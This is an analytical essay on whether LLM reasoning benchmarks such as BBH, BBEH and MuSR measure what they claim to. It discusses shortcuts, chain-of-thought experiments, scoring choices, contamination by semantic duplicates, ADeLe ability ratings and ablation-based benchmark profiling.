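At least one BBH task has an obvious shortcut, although Epoch AI says that the benchmark's problems are "crafted to avoid shortcuts". In "geometric shapes", the model reads a line of SVG, a text format for drawings, and names the shape it would produce. The letter M puts the pen down at a point, and each L draws a straight line to another point. The task is supposed to require working out what the drawing looks like, but a solver can ignore the coordinates and count the Ls. Three L commands mean "triangle", and in an item that Kearns reproduces, eight mean "octagon".

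Counting commands can identify an octagon if the drawing uses one L per side, but an extra L halfway along one side would raise the count without changing the shape. Counting also can't separate a kite from a rectangle, and both are among the options. Items with redundant commands would show whether a model follows the drawing or counts letters. Without such items, a high score alone can't establish that a model can picture shapes, although the existence of the shortcut doesn't prove that models use it.

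Researchers often put a few worked examples before each BBH question, with the reasoning written out, so that the model will write out its own reasoning before answering. This is called chain-of-thought prompting, and it raised BBH scores considerably. Schaeffer and colleagues tested many people's explanation for the gain, that the prompts unlocked human-like reasoning in large models, by making the reasoning in the examples logically invalid.

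They gave Codex the BBH questions in three ways: with no written reasoning, with three sound worked examples per task, and with three unsound ones, all of which still ended in the correct answer. The unsound example for the Boolean item above kept a correct statement of the order of operations, followed by a claim that English does not permit multiple negatives. It then crossed out one "not" after another until it reached "not True". The unsound example for a question about dates included the line "If tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018", but still arrived at the right date for a year ago.

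Examples with sound reasoning gave the best average accuracy, but those with unsound reasoning came close behind, and both beat prompts without any reasoning. No type of prompt was best on every task. Schaeffer and colleagues also found errors in the worked examples that BBH's creators had published for at least three tasks. In one, −41 became −61 partway through, and the example then gave −61 × −3 as 123. That product is 183, but 123 was the correct answer to the original problem. Another error was a misspelled name rather than a logical mistake. BBH's creators confirmed all three errors.

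The experiment gives good reason to doubt that models improved by learning valid logic from the examples. The examples may instead have shown the model what form an answer should take, or prompted it to write down intermediate steps, which would help on a task like tracking balls even if the demonstration were poor. A jump in BBH scores after a change of prompt is therefore weak evidence of a new reasoning ability.

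These results do not show that Codex answered without reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues changed the examples in the prompts and counted correct final answers, but did not check whether the steps Codex wrote were valid. Codex may have reasoned correctly despite the flawed examples, especially since they kept some correct rules and all the correct answers. For the same reason, the conclusion that "completely illogical reasoning" in prompts does little harm is too strong. They also tested only Codex, with one version of each altered example, so the result may not apply to later models, many of which write out their reasoning without any examples.

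How a score was produced matters for the same reason. Hugging Face's leaderboard took whichever option letter the model gave the highest probability, so models never wrote out any working. Chain-of-thought prompting uses the same BBH questions but has models write out their working before they answer. The difference is roughly like that between a mental arithmetic test and one that allows paper.

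### Saturation and BIG-Bench Extra Hard

Within about two years, the best models reached nearly perfect scores on many BBH tasks, so the benchmark lost most of its use for comparing leading models. *SUPERNOVA* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, describes most modern models as having saturated it. In 2025 a new team released a replacement, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), which swaps each of the 23 tasks for a harder one meant to test a similar skill. BBEH has 4,520 questions, with 200 for each task except one, which has 120.

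The skills include multi-step deduction, tracking objects and times in long texts, learning new rules from examples, finding errors, and reasoning about causes. SUPERNOVA also mentions sarcasm and humour, so the new benchmark keeps BBH's breadth, including the parts that are hardest to describe as reasoning.

BBEH's official score is a harmonic mean, which punishes uneven performance. For accuracies a₁ to aₙ on n tasks,

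H = n / (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/aₙ)

A model that scores 50% on each of two tasks has the same ordinary average as one that scores 90% and 10%, but their harmonic means are 50% and 18%. Even with 23 tasks, one very low score can sharply reduce the harmonic mean. Scoring 80% on 22 tasks and 2% on the last gives an ordinary average of 77% and a harmonic mean of 30%. The official version adjusts the formula slightly because a single zero would make it unusable.

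The harmonic mean is a reasonable choice if "general reasoning" means being competent at everything on the list, because a model can't make up for failing at deduction by excelling at object counting. But it also magnifies failures unrelated to reasoning. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reports BBEH results for several open models, along with how often the scoring software could not find an answer in the model's output. For Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the software found no answer 42.9% of the time. The model's ordinary accuracy was 7.9% and its harmonic mean was 3.1%.

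| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Best general-purpose model at launch (2025) | 23.9% | 9.8% |
| Best reasoning model at launch (2025) | 54.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 7.9% | 3.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 74.4% | not reported |
| Gemma 4 12B (2026) | 53.0% | not reported |

If every missing answer counted as wrong, Llama-3.1 8B was right on about 14% of the questions where the software found an answer. That figure probably overstates its ability, since a model may be more likely to keep writing without reaching an answer when a question is hard. Still, the official score of 3.1% may reflect unfinished or badly formatted answers as well as poor reasoning.

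The Gemma figures come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which labels them as micro averages, meaning the share of all questions answered correctly. The 74.4% should therefore be compared with 54.2% at launch, a gain of about 20 points. Comparing it with the official 44.8% would make the gain look like about 30 points. Readers could easily make this mistake because the public model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, gives the 74.4% without naming the type of average. Papers still differ in which average they use. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) uses the harmonic mean, and states that even the strongest reasoning models get only modest scores on BBEH.

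That description is out of date if we measure ordinary accuracy. Gemma 4 31B is small enough to run on a good workstation and ranked 43rd in a public ranking based on human votes in June 2026, so leading closed models may well score higher on BBEH. The 12-billion-parameter version nearly matches the best model of early 2025. BBEH isn't saturated at 74.4%, but it is heading toward saturation, as BBH did.

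### A harder test with the same gap

BBEH clearly fixed the difficulty problem for a while. It may also have removed some shortcuts, since it uses new tasks instead of adding harder questions to the old ones. But a model can still earn points by giving the same answer to every question in a task. *ReSyn* (2026), another paper on training models to reason, reports that a model of about 7 billion parameters scored lower than a rule that always gives the most common correct answer for each task. After further training the model reached 14.29%, a relative gain of about 27%. The paper presents this as a sign that its training carries over to harder reasoning problems. That may be right, but at scores this low a model could also improve by learning which kinds of answer to give.

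The larger problem is the choice of skills, which harder questions don't address. BBEH takes its list from BBH, which took its list from whatever the models of 2022 could not do. That is why a 2026 reasoning score includes sarcasm. Anyone who defends the list as a composite, in which "general reasoning" just means doing well at these 23 things, has to explain why they belong together and why failing at one should count as heavily as it does under the harmonic mean.

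Pairing old and new tasks makes a direct test possible. If the old and new Boolean tasks measure the same skill, models' scores on them should agree more closely than scores on the old Boolean task and the new sarcasm task. This is Campbell and Fiske's pattern of convergent and discriminant evidence, and each of the 23 pairs can be checked for it. T5Gemma 2 reports overall scores on both benchmarks for eight small models, and the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.88. But the models differ greatly in size, and larger models tend to do better on almost anything. Their BBH scores run from 10.0% to 80.4%, while none gets above 10.6% on BBEH, where guesswork and common answers could account for much of the score. The strongest models are unsuitable too, because they score near the ceiling on BBH. A fair test would need models in between, such as the smaller Gemma 4 models, and enough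 BBH tasks on which their scores still differ.

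## MuSR: reasoning, long reading or familiarity with the template

Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023) began *MuSR* (Multistep Soft Reasoning) with a description of the reasoning they wanted to test, whereas BBH's creators began with tasks that models failed. They wanted problems that take several steps, depend on unstated common sense, and come as a story rather than a list of facts. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to write 756 of them: 250 murder mysteries, 256 questions about where people think an object is, and 250 problems about assigning people to jobs. A program sets each answer before GPT-4 writes the story, so GPT-4 doesn't have to be able to solve the problems it writes.

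### From facts to a story

A murder mystery takes three stages to make:

1. A program sets the facts that decide the answer. It creates two suspects, picks one at random as the murderer, and gives the murderer a means, a motive and an opportunity. The innocent suspect gets two of the three, plus a suspicious fact that has no bearing on the crime.
2. GPT-4 explains each fact. It breaks the fact into two statements that could appear in a story and a commonsense premise that connects them to it, then breaks those statements down in the same way. The result is a reasoning tree. Keyword checks reject giveaways, such as the word "motive" low down in the tree.
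3. GPT-4 writes the story from the statements at the bottom of the tree and leaves out the commonsense premises, which readers have to supply. It writes a separate chapter for each suspect, because it tends to drop facts when it has to cover them all at once.

In one of the stories, someone kills a man called Mack with a nunchaku, a martial arts weapon, at a bungee jumping site. The suspects are Mackenzie and Ana. This branch of the tree, slightly reworded, gives Mackenzie a means:

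- Mackenzie has a means.
  - Mackenzie is skilled with nunchaku.
    - Story: Mackenzie practises martial arts, including nunchaku.
    - Story: Martial arts training includes nunchaku techniques.
    - Common sense: People who practise with a weapon can become skilled with it.
  - Mackenzie owns nunchaku.
    - Story: Cameras recorded Mackenzie buying nunchaku.
    - Story: The detective found nunchaku among Mackenzie's things.
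    - Common sense: Someone who buys a weapon and keeps one at home owns it.
  - Common sense: Someone who owns a weapon and can use it has the means to kill with it.

A reader works upward from the story lines. Other branches give Mackenzie an opportunity (Mackenzie admits being at the site, and witnesses confirm it) and a motive (jealousy, because Mack became team captain instead of Mackenzie). Ana travelled to the site with Mack, who mocked her religion, so she has an opportunity and a motive too. She also cleans her car obsessively, which is the irrelevant suspicious fact. But nothing connects her to the weapon, so the murderer is Mackenzie.

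The labelled answer is reliable only if the story is faithful to the tree. GPT-4 expands each fact separately, so the results can contradict each other. In this story, records show nobody else at the site that day, although witnesses saw Mackenzie there. In another, a chef called Rosemary is innocent because she had no opportunity to kill a man in a casino, yet the detective walks out of her kitchen onto the casino floor. The instruction to choose the suspect with the better-established case allows for such contradictions.

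### Object placement and team allocation

In the object placement stories, people move things and others may or may not notice. For example, Emma moves earphones from a recording booth to the producer's desk while Ricky, a musician, is busy with his lyrics. The correct answer to where Ricky would look for them is the booth. Danny, an assistant, also misses the move, but he notices the earphones later when he puts a notebook on the same desk. The program gives each bystander a one-in-three chance of seeing a move, and the reasoning tree includes the reason they did or didn't see it.

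In team allocation, three people have to cover two jobs, so two of them must work together. The program gives each person a skill of 0, 1 or 2 at each job and gives each pair a teamwork score. The best allocation has the highest total of skill and teamwork, which must be at least 2 points above the next highest. The story replaces the numbers with anecdotes about people's experience, preferences and quarrels.

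### Scores in 2023

| | Murder mysteries | Object placement | Team allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% | 24.6% | 33.3% |
| Llama 2 70B, told the scheme | 48.8% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-3.5, told the scheme | 61.6% | 46.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4, question only | 64.8% | 43.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4, told to reason step by step | 65.6% | 41.8% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4, also told the scheme | 80.4% | 60.9% | 68.4% |
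| GPT-4, also shown a solved example | 86.0% | 72.3% | 88.4% |
| People, majority vote of three | 94.1% | 95.0% | 100.0% |

Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step barely changed its scores, but explaining the scheme, for instance that a murderer needs a means, a motive and an opportunity, raised them by 15 points on the mysteries and 19 on object placement.

The human solvers could also see the scheme. Sprague and colleagues recruited seven solvers, including four of the paper's co-authors, who worked on 34 to 40 problems per domain. Their scores show that people who know the scheme can solve the stories, but not how well someone new to it would do.

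Sprague and colleagues also tried two crude rules. Choosing the suspect with the longest chapter scored 50.0%, which is exactly chance. Choosing the location that the story mentions most often scored 35.9% on object placement. They describe both results as near chance, but the second is 11 points above it, which is probably too large a margin for luck on 256 questions. A model may therefore be able to earn part of its object placement score without understanding who saw what.

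The researchers tested whether the full procedure was necessary by removing parts of it and generating 25 examples per domain. When GPT-4 wrote a whole mystery from the tree at once, it left out about a third of the facts. Writing in chapters raised the share it kept to 93%. Adding the keyword checks then raised GPT-4's accuracy at solving the mysteries from 60% to 84%, which the researchers took as a sign that the stories had become less ambiguous. But on object placement, accuracy fell from 78% to 58% as they restored more of the procedure. Hard stories and faulty ones can both lower a model's accuracy, so the human scores are better evidence that the finished problems are sound.

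### What the score could measure

Sprague and colleagues interpret MuSR scores as measuring multistep commonsense reasoning. If they are right, accuracy should fall as the reasoning trees get deeper, even if the stories stay the same length, and rise when the stories state the commonsense premises outright. The first prediction is hard to test with their method because GPT-4 often failed to produce useful trees more than two levels deep.

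Later models do better with written reasoning, which also fits this reading. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models with and without it. GPT-4o rose from 70.8% to 87.6% on the mysteries and from 45.3% to 67.6% on object placement. If we leave out Llama 2 7B, an old and weak model, the other 13 rank in nearly the same order on the mysteries with and without written reasoning (ρ = 0.90), but on object placement the two rankings are unrelated (ρ = −0.09). When models had to answer the object placement questions at once, Gemma 2 9B, a small model, came first and GPT-4o was near the bottom. Scores on these immediate answers therefore don't reflect the ability that models show when they work through the questions.

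Hugging Face chose MuSR for its leaderboard as a test of reasoning over long texts. Its staff noticed that the best performers could take in at least 10,000 tokens (word fragments). But a 1,000-word story is far shorter than that, and those models may have been better in other ways. A direct test would replace the story with a short list of the statements it was generated from. If accuracy rose sharply, reading the story would have been the main difficulty, and adding irrelevant paragraphs to it should then lower accuracy.

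For object placement only, the score may instead measure how well a model tracks people's beliefs. If so, errors should cluster on questions about people who did not see an object being moved, and scores should correlate more strongly with other tests of belief tracking than with team allocation.

Finally, a score may mostly reflect knowledge of the fixed scheme behind the stories. If so, a model that learns the scheme should improve sharply on new MuSR stories, but not on problems with a different structure. GPT-4 improved when the scheme was explained to it, which suggests this may be true.

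*ABACUS* (Wang and Zang, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Wang and Zang gave Kimi K3, a large model, 20 solved examples from each domain and had it write a fixed list of questions to ask about every story and a program to combine the answers. Kev-4B, a small model that only chooses among answers supplied to it, then answered the questions. For a mystery, it might rate each suspect's means, motive and opportunity, and the program would add up the ratings.

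| | Murder mysteries | Object placement | Team allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B, answering directly | 54.0% | 52.9% | 59.0% |
| Kev-4B, using the fixed scheme | 86.7% | 70.4% | 94.7% |
| Kimi K3, reasoning at length | 84.5% | 82.7% | 86.0% |

Kev-4B evidently understood enough of each mystery to judge the separate points, but couldn't put them together by itself. With the scheme, it slightly outscored Kimi K3 on the mysteries. A strong model can lose points by reading more into a story than the scheme requires. In one mystery, Kimi K3 invented a blackmail plot and picked the wrong suspect, although the other suspect had an explicit motive of revenge.

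The scheme depended on judgments of the story at hand. When Wang and Zang instead fed the programs Kev-4B's judgments of other stories, average accuracy over nine narrative tasks, including MuSR's three, fell from 84.7% to 48.7%. They also compared each program with simple addition of the same judgments, which did just as well on mysteries and team allocation. On object placement, programs that could update a person's belief only when that person saw a move did 16.8 points better than addition. *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* (2026) similarly divides the work on these stories into listing the moves, listing what people discover later, and working out what the person believes. Belief tracking therefore matters for one of MuSR's domains and apparently little for the others, and an overall average hides the difference.

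Devising the scheme is arguably the reasoning itself, and Kev-4B's scheme came from Kimi K3. But each domain has only one scheme to devise. A model that already has it can apply it to all 250 mysteries, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model could devise a new one.

### Correlations between scores near chance

In 2024, Hugging Face reported that few models beat random guessing on MuSR. This limits what can be learned from the correlations between MuSR and other benchmarks on Hugging Face's leaderboard. On 250 two-choice mysteries, a random guesser's score has a standard error of 3.2 points, so most guessers would score between 44% and 56%. If every model guessed independently, MuSR scores would have no systematic correlation with scores on other benchmarks, whatever skills the stories require.

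When models differ slightly in ability, luck weakens the correlation instead of removing it:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between models. Suppose the models' true scores on the mysteries have a standard deviation of 2 points. The reliability is then 2² / (2² + 3.2²) ≈ 0.28, where 3.2 points is the standard deviation of the error. If the true correlation with another test is 0.80 and that test's reliability is 0.95, the observed correlation will be only about 0.41. A reader could mistake this low correlation for evidence that the mysteries test a separate ability. Guessing can also create false agreement, for example if several models tend to choose the first option.

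Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, analysed the leaderboard's six benchmarks and found that MuSR was fairly weakly linked to the factor they share, with a loading of 0.60 on raw scores and 0.52 after correction for chance. At a loading of 0.52, the shared factor accounts for about 27% of the variance in MuSR scores. The rest could be an ability that only MuSR tests, or noise.

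The correction also changed which benchmark MuSR most resembled once the shared factor was removed. Before the correction, it was GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and Federiakin suggested that both benchmarks require models to keep track of a lot of context. Afterwards it was BBH, and the suggested explanation became multistep reasoning. Because the correction changed only the scale of the scores and not the models' answers, these explanations are weak evidence about what MuSR measures.

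### Training on rewritten stories

If models can learn the scheme, training on stories like MuSR's could raise their scores even without copies of the test. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* using "semantic duplicates", training examples that pose the same underlying problem as a test item in different words. They call training on such examples soft contamination.

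They first looked for duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They searched 1% of the general text and all the data from the later stages of training, and found nothing like MuSR. But they found semantic duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a set from Codeforces, a programming competition site. They also found exact copies of at least half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles. Olmo's developers have since fixed that error. Standard filters look for matching strings of text, and the best one removed only 6.5% of the semantic duplicates in the Codeforces set.

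Since MuSR had no natural duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues created duplicates from the published reasoning trees of the murder mysteries. In the mildest version, GPT-4 wrote a new story from the same tree. In the second, they also replaced the branch for the irrelevant suspicious fact. In the third, they replaced every branch belonging to the innocent suspect. The murderer and the reasoning needed to identify them stayed the same.

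They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the mysteries, with worked solutions written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on the original stories from both halves. They did the same for ZebraLogic and MBPP. Each benchmark had a control, a supposedly related test that should improve if the model had gained a broader ability. The controls were True Detective (mysteries written by people), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HumanEval (Python problems).

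| Training | Half with duplicates | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR mysteries:** none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| New story, same tree | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| Irrelevant branch replaced | 85.7% | 86.0% | 28.3% |
| All the innocent suspect's branches replaced | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| **ZebraLogic:** none | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
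| Reworded | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| Reworded, clues shuffled, categories swapped | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
| **MBPP:** none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| New Python solutions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on stories it had never seen in any form, just as much as on stories it had seen. It can't have done this by memorizing the murderer in each story, so it must have learned something that applies to all the mysteries, most likely how to check suspects for means, motive and opportunity.

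Results on the other benchmarks differed. Training on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and training on the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Those results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on many of the puzzles. With MBPP, training on exact copies mainly helped on the copied problems, while training on new solutions helped on both halves and raised the HumanEval score by 12 points. That looks like a broader gain in programming, though both benchmarks consist of problems that require similar short functions.

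Spiesberger and colleagues call an improvement shallow if it extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related ones. The MuSR result fits that description, but the evidence that the gain was limited to MuSR is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the control, True Detective, where guessing gives about 24%, so a real improvement might not have shown up there. Scores on six other benchmarks, several of them tests of common sense, changed by less than 1.5 points. But their questions are mostly short and need few steps, so better multistep reasoning might not show up in them either.

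A further experiment used a smaller dose. From the MBPP search, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test problem. They therefore took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 with rewritten mysteries, four for each of 125 stories. After ten passes through the data, they compared accuracy on the other 125 stories with that of models trained on ordinary examples only:

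| Model | Ordinary examples only | With rewritten mysteries | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

All three models gained 10 to 11 points, although part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the model trained without mysteries got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. It is doubtful that the dose is realistic for MuSR. Mysteries built on its scheme made up 5% of the training examples, and since training on each one helps with the others, that total probably matters more than the number of duplicates per story. The search of Olmo 3's data found no duplicates. A developer who generates large amounts of synthetic training data could reach that dose, but the experiment doesn't show that any released model gained its MuSR score this way.

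Testing a model on new problems in the same style is a common check for contamination, but it can miss familiarity with the template. Zhang and colleagues used this check on GSM8K, writing new problems to catch models that had memorized the old ones. Training on 125 examples and their worked solutions raised Olmo 3's score on MuSR from 66% to about 87%, and the model would have passed the same check because it did equally well on unseen stories. It did get better at solving these mysteries, but because so few examples were enough, a similar rise in a new model is weak evidence of better reasoning in general.

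Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control on which the model already scores well above chance, taken from the same field. For MuSR, a good control might be a set of stories made by the same procedure but with a different rule for identifying the culprit. A model that had only learned to check for means, motive and opportunity would gain little on these stories.

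## Finding out which abilities each item demands

Reading a few dozen questions is enough to see that BBH includes sarcasm and that MuSR's mysteries follow a template, but reading whole benchmarks this way takes too long. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate 16,108 items, from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, on the level of various abilities they demand. They call the rated collection ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels.

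### Rating one item

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure what makes an item harder without demanding more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that a model has seen something similar, and volume is how long a competent person would need. A separate measure, unguessability, gives the chance that a guess would be wrong.

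Each scale runs from 0 to 5+, and a rubric describes every level and gives three examples of it. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) should be able to solve an item at level l, or one in ten at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 4. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study.

In one item, Miranda enlarges a picture 4 cm wide and 6 cm long in proportion until it is 10 cm wide. The solver has to choose the new length, 6 × 10/4 = 15 cm, from ten options, so a random guess fails 90% of the time. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that did the rating, put the item at level 2 for knowledge of formal sciences, which include mathematics. Human raters chose the same level, and no other demand was higher.

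To measure a model's knowledge of formal sciences, Zhou and colleagues use only items on which no other demand exceeds that one. Miranda's picture is one of 457 such items at level 2. They work out the model's accuracy at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the demand level, k is the steepness of the curve and a is the model's ability, the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. Its accuracy on the relevant items is 62%, but this would fall below 40% if the test repeated its level-5 items 500 times. The ability estimate would stay at 4.3, because accuracy at each level would be the same.

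Comparing a model's abilities with a benchmark's demands can explain scores that seem to conflict. A 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in abstraction. It took four tests that people cite as evidence about reasoning:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Low; typically 2 for quantitative and 1 for logical reasoning |
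| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Reasoning mostly at level 3, some at 4 |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Reasoning around 3, with high demands for scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning mostly at level 4, a little at 5 |

The profiles predict the broad pattern but underestimate the last drop. A model with an ability of 4.3 should have slightly better than even odds at level 4, yet this one solved fewer than one in seven of the hard Olympiad problems. Those problems combine several heavy demands, which may account for some of the gap.

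### How good are the ratings?

Five co-authors rated 900 items, with three rating each item. They then discussed their larger disagreements and settled on a consensus. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index that is 1 when raters agree exactly and 0 when their ratings vary as much as random ones would. The index averaged 0.83 among the human raters before their discussion and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the consensus.

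These figures are less impressive than they look, because two raters who are one level apart on a six-level scale still score 0.83. GPT-4o could therefore be a level off on many items. Some errors were larger. For a question about the results of fertilization, GPT-4o rated the required knowledge of applied sciences at 4, while the human consensus was 0.

The ratings don't depend heavily on which strong model produces them. DeepSeek-V3's ratings agreed with the human consensus almost as well as GPT-4o's (0.83), though those of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did worse (0.74). When GPT-4o rated 200 multiple-choice questions again with the options shuffled, its two sets of ratings agreed at 0.92. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its successes were the easiest to predict. This probably isn't because it rated items by what it found hard itself, since it was still the most predictable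 model when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating.

Prediction is a stronger test, because useful ratings should show which items a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model and measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.50. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones:

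| Information given to the predictor | New items, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 scales and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful of these | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A language model trained on the text of the questions matched the full set of ratings on familiar tasks (0.84) but fell behind on new tasks (0.79) and new benchmarks. The ratings therefore contain information that carries over to unfamiliar material. But on a new benchmark, asking GPT-4o how hard each question is achieves 0.70, and the full set of ratings adds only 0.05. This modestly supports the claim that each scale captures the ability it is named after.

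The models are also old, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful ones have appeared since it developed this version. The strongest model tested, OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, already solved 84% of the items. Few items are harder than level 5, so estimates for current models would rest largely on extending the curve beyond the data.

### Labels compared with demands

Zhou and colleagues then compared what each benchmark claims to measure with what its items demand. They counted a benchmark as sensitive to an ability if the average demand was at least 2 and the standard deviation at least 1, so that the items covered a range of difficulty. They also wanted average demands below 2 on everything outside the claim. No benchmark did well on both counts. These are some of the results:

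| Benchmark | Claimed abilities it was sensitive to | Others it was sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| SciBench | 2 of 5: applied and natural sciences | None |
| Omni-MATH | 2 of 4: abstraction, logical reasoning | Attention, identifying relevant information |
| MMLU-Pro | 1 of 6: applied sciences | None |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 0 of 2 | Abstraction, identifying relevant information |
| Civil Service Examination | 0 of 1 | Applied and social sciences |
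| MedCalcBench | 0 of 3 | Attention |
| TempReason | 0 of 1 | Everyday knowledge |

MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but its items differ most in how much attention it takes to find the patient's details. TempReason and TimeQA test reasoning about time, but their items cover too narrow a range of reasoning demands to separate weak models from strong ones.

The ADeLe Team's chart of these results labels the abilities that failed the test "claimed, not measured", which is too strong. A benchmark whose items all demanded level-4 logic would fail because its demands didn't vary, even though it would be a good test of whether models can handle logic at that level. Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad problems, has an average demand for logical reasoning of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1.0. With slightly less variation, it would have counted as not measuring logical reasoning. Several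 other results are equally close to the cut-offs, and the ratings are often off by a level, which could change whether those abilities pass or fail.

The profiles are more informative than these verdicts. Zhou and colleagues found that GPQA's heaviest demands are for knowledge. Its harder subset, GPQA Diamond, demands more knowledge but slightly less reasoning than the full set, which supports Salaudeen and colleagues' doubts about treating GPQA as a test of general reasoning. In BIG-Bench Extra Hard, most of the reasoning demands are at levels 3 and 4, and much of the added difficulty comes from longer and more unusual items.

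Volume also matters in the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study that gave models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between pegs. Accuracy collapsed on the larger puzzles, and many readers concluded that the models couldn't reason. Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to volume. Five discs take 31 moves and ten take 1,023, so a solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish the small puzzle in 97% of attempts and the large one in only 36%. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that carrying out a long procedure without error isn't part of reasoning, and some definitions of reasoning would include it.

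### Human scales and machine shortcuts

The scales draw on research into human, animal and artificial intelligence, including the CHC theory that Freiesleben recommends. Zhou and colleagues treat two abilities as distinct if someone can imagine many tasks that need a lot of one and little of the other. They don't assume that abilities correlate in models as they do in people. Their criterion also avoids a problem with factor methods, which infer abilities from correlations between scores and can give different results for different samples of models.

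But the levels still refer to people, and they look badly calibrated to what people can do. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Sally–Anne test, a very short story with the same kind of question as MuSR's object placement stories, could be at level 4 for understanding other minds. The rule of thumb implies that only one person in 1,000 could answer it correctly, but most children can by the age of about five. It also implies that only one person in ten could work out the length of Miranda's picture, when far more can. Zhou and colleagues leave proper calibration to future work, so a 4 in one ability may not be comparable to a 4 in another.

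Even if the levels don't match human success rates, they could still be useful for models, as long as models fail more often when the demand is higher. When Zhou and colleagues tested each demand using only the items where it was the highest, success fell as the demand rose on every scale except spatial reasoning, though the relationship was weak on a few others, such as knowledge of social sciences.

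A more basic limitation is that a rubric describes what an item seems to require, but a model may solve the item some other way. A rater would probably give BBH's "geometric shapes" task a high score for spatial reasoning, but a model that counts drawing commands needs almost none. The unguessability rating is meant to account for obvious cues, but it can do so only when the rater notices them.

### Disabling part of a model

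Researchers can look for such shortcuts by interfering with the model. If disabling the parts it uses for spatial reasoning doesn't lower its score on "geometric shapes", it is probably solving the task another way. This is the kind of evidence the causal account of validity asks for, and *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) describes a way to collect it for ten abilities and ten benchmarks:

1. Choose an ability and a diagnostic dataset that is supposed to require it.
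2. Rank the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, by their importance for that ability. The ranking uses gradients, which show how much a small change in each parameter would affect the model's errors.
3. Set the top 1.024% of the parameters in certain layers to zero. These are the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately.
4. Run the original and the damaged model on every benchmark and calculate how much of the score above chance has gone.

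The result is the Ability Impact Score:

impact = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − chance)

Suppose a model scores 75% on a benchmark with four options per question, and 60% after researchers disable the model's deduction parameters. Guessing would score 25%, so the impact is (75 − 60) / (75 − 25) = 0.30, meaning the model has lost 30% of its advantage over guessing. Repeating this for all ten abilities gives the benchmark's profile. If disabling deduction barely lowered scores on a test labelled "reasoning", but disabling recall lowered them sharply, the label would be doubtful.

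A large impact can also mean that the damage was general, because parameters that matter for deduction may also matter for understanding the question or writing an answer in the right format. If the damaged model loses 30% of its advantage on a deduction benchmark and 28% on a spelling test, the researchers have mostly made it worse overall. They can check for this by zeroing the same number of randomly chosen parameters, but this control is weak because most parameters matter less than the ones at the top of any ranking.

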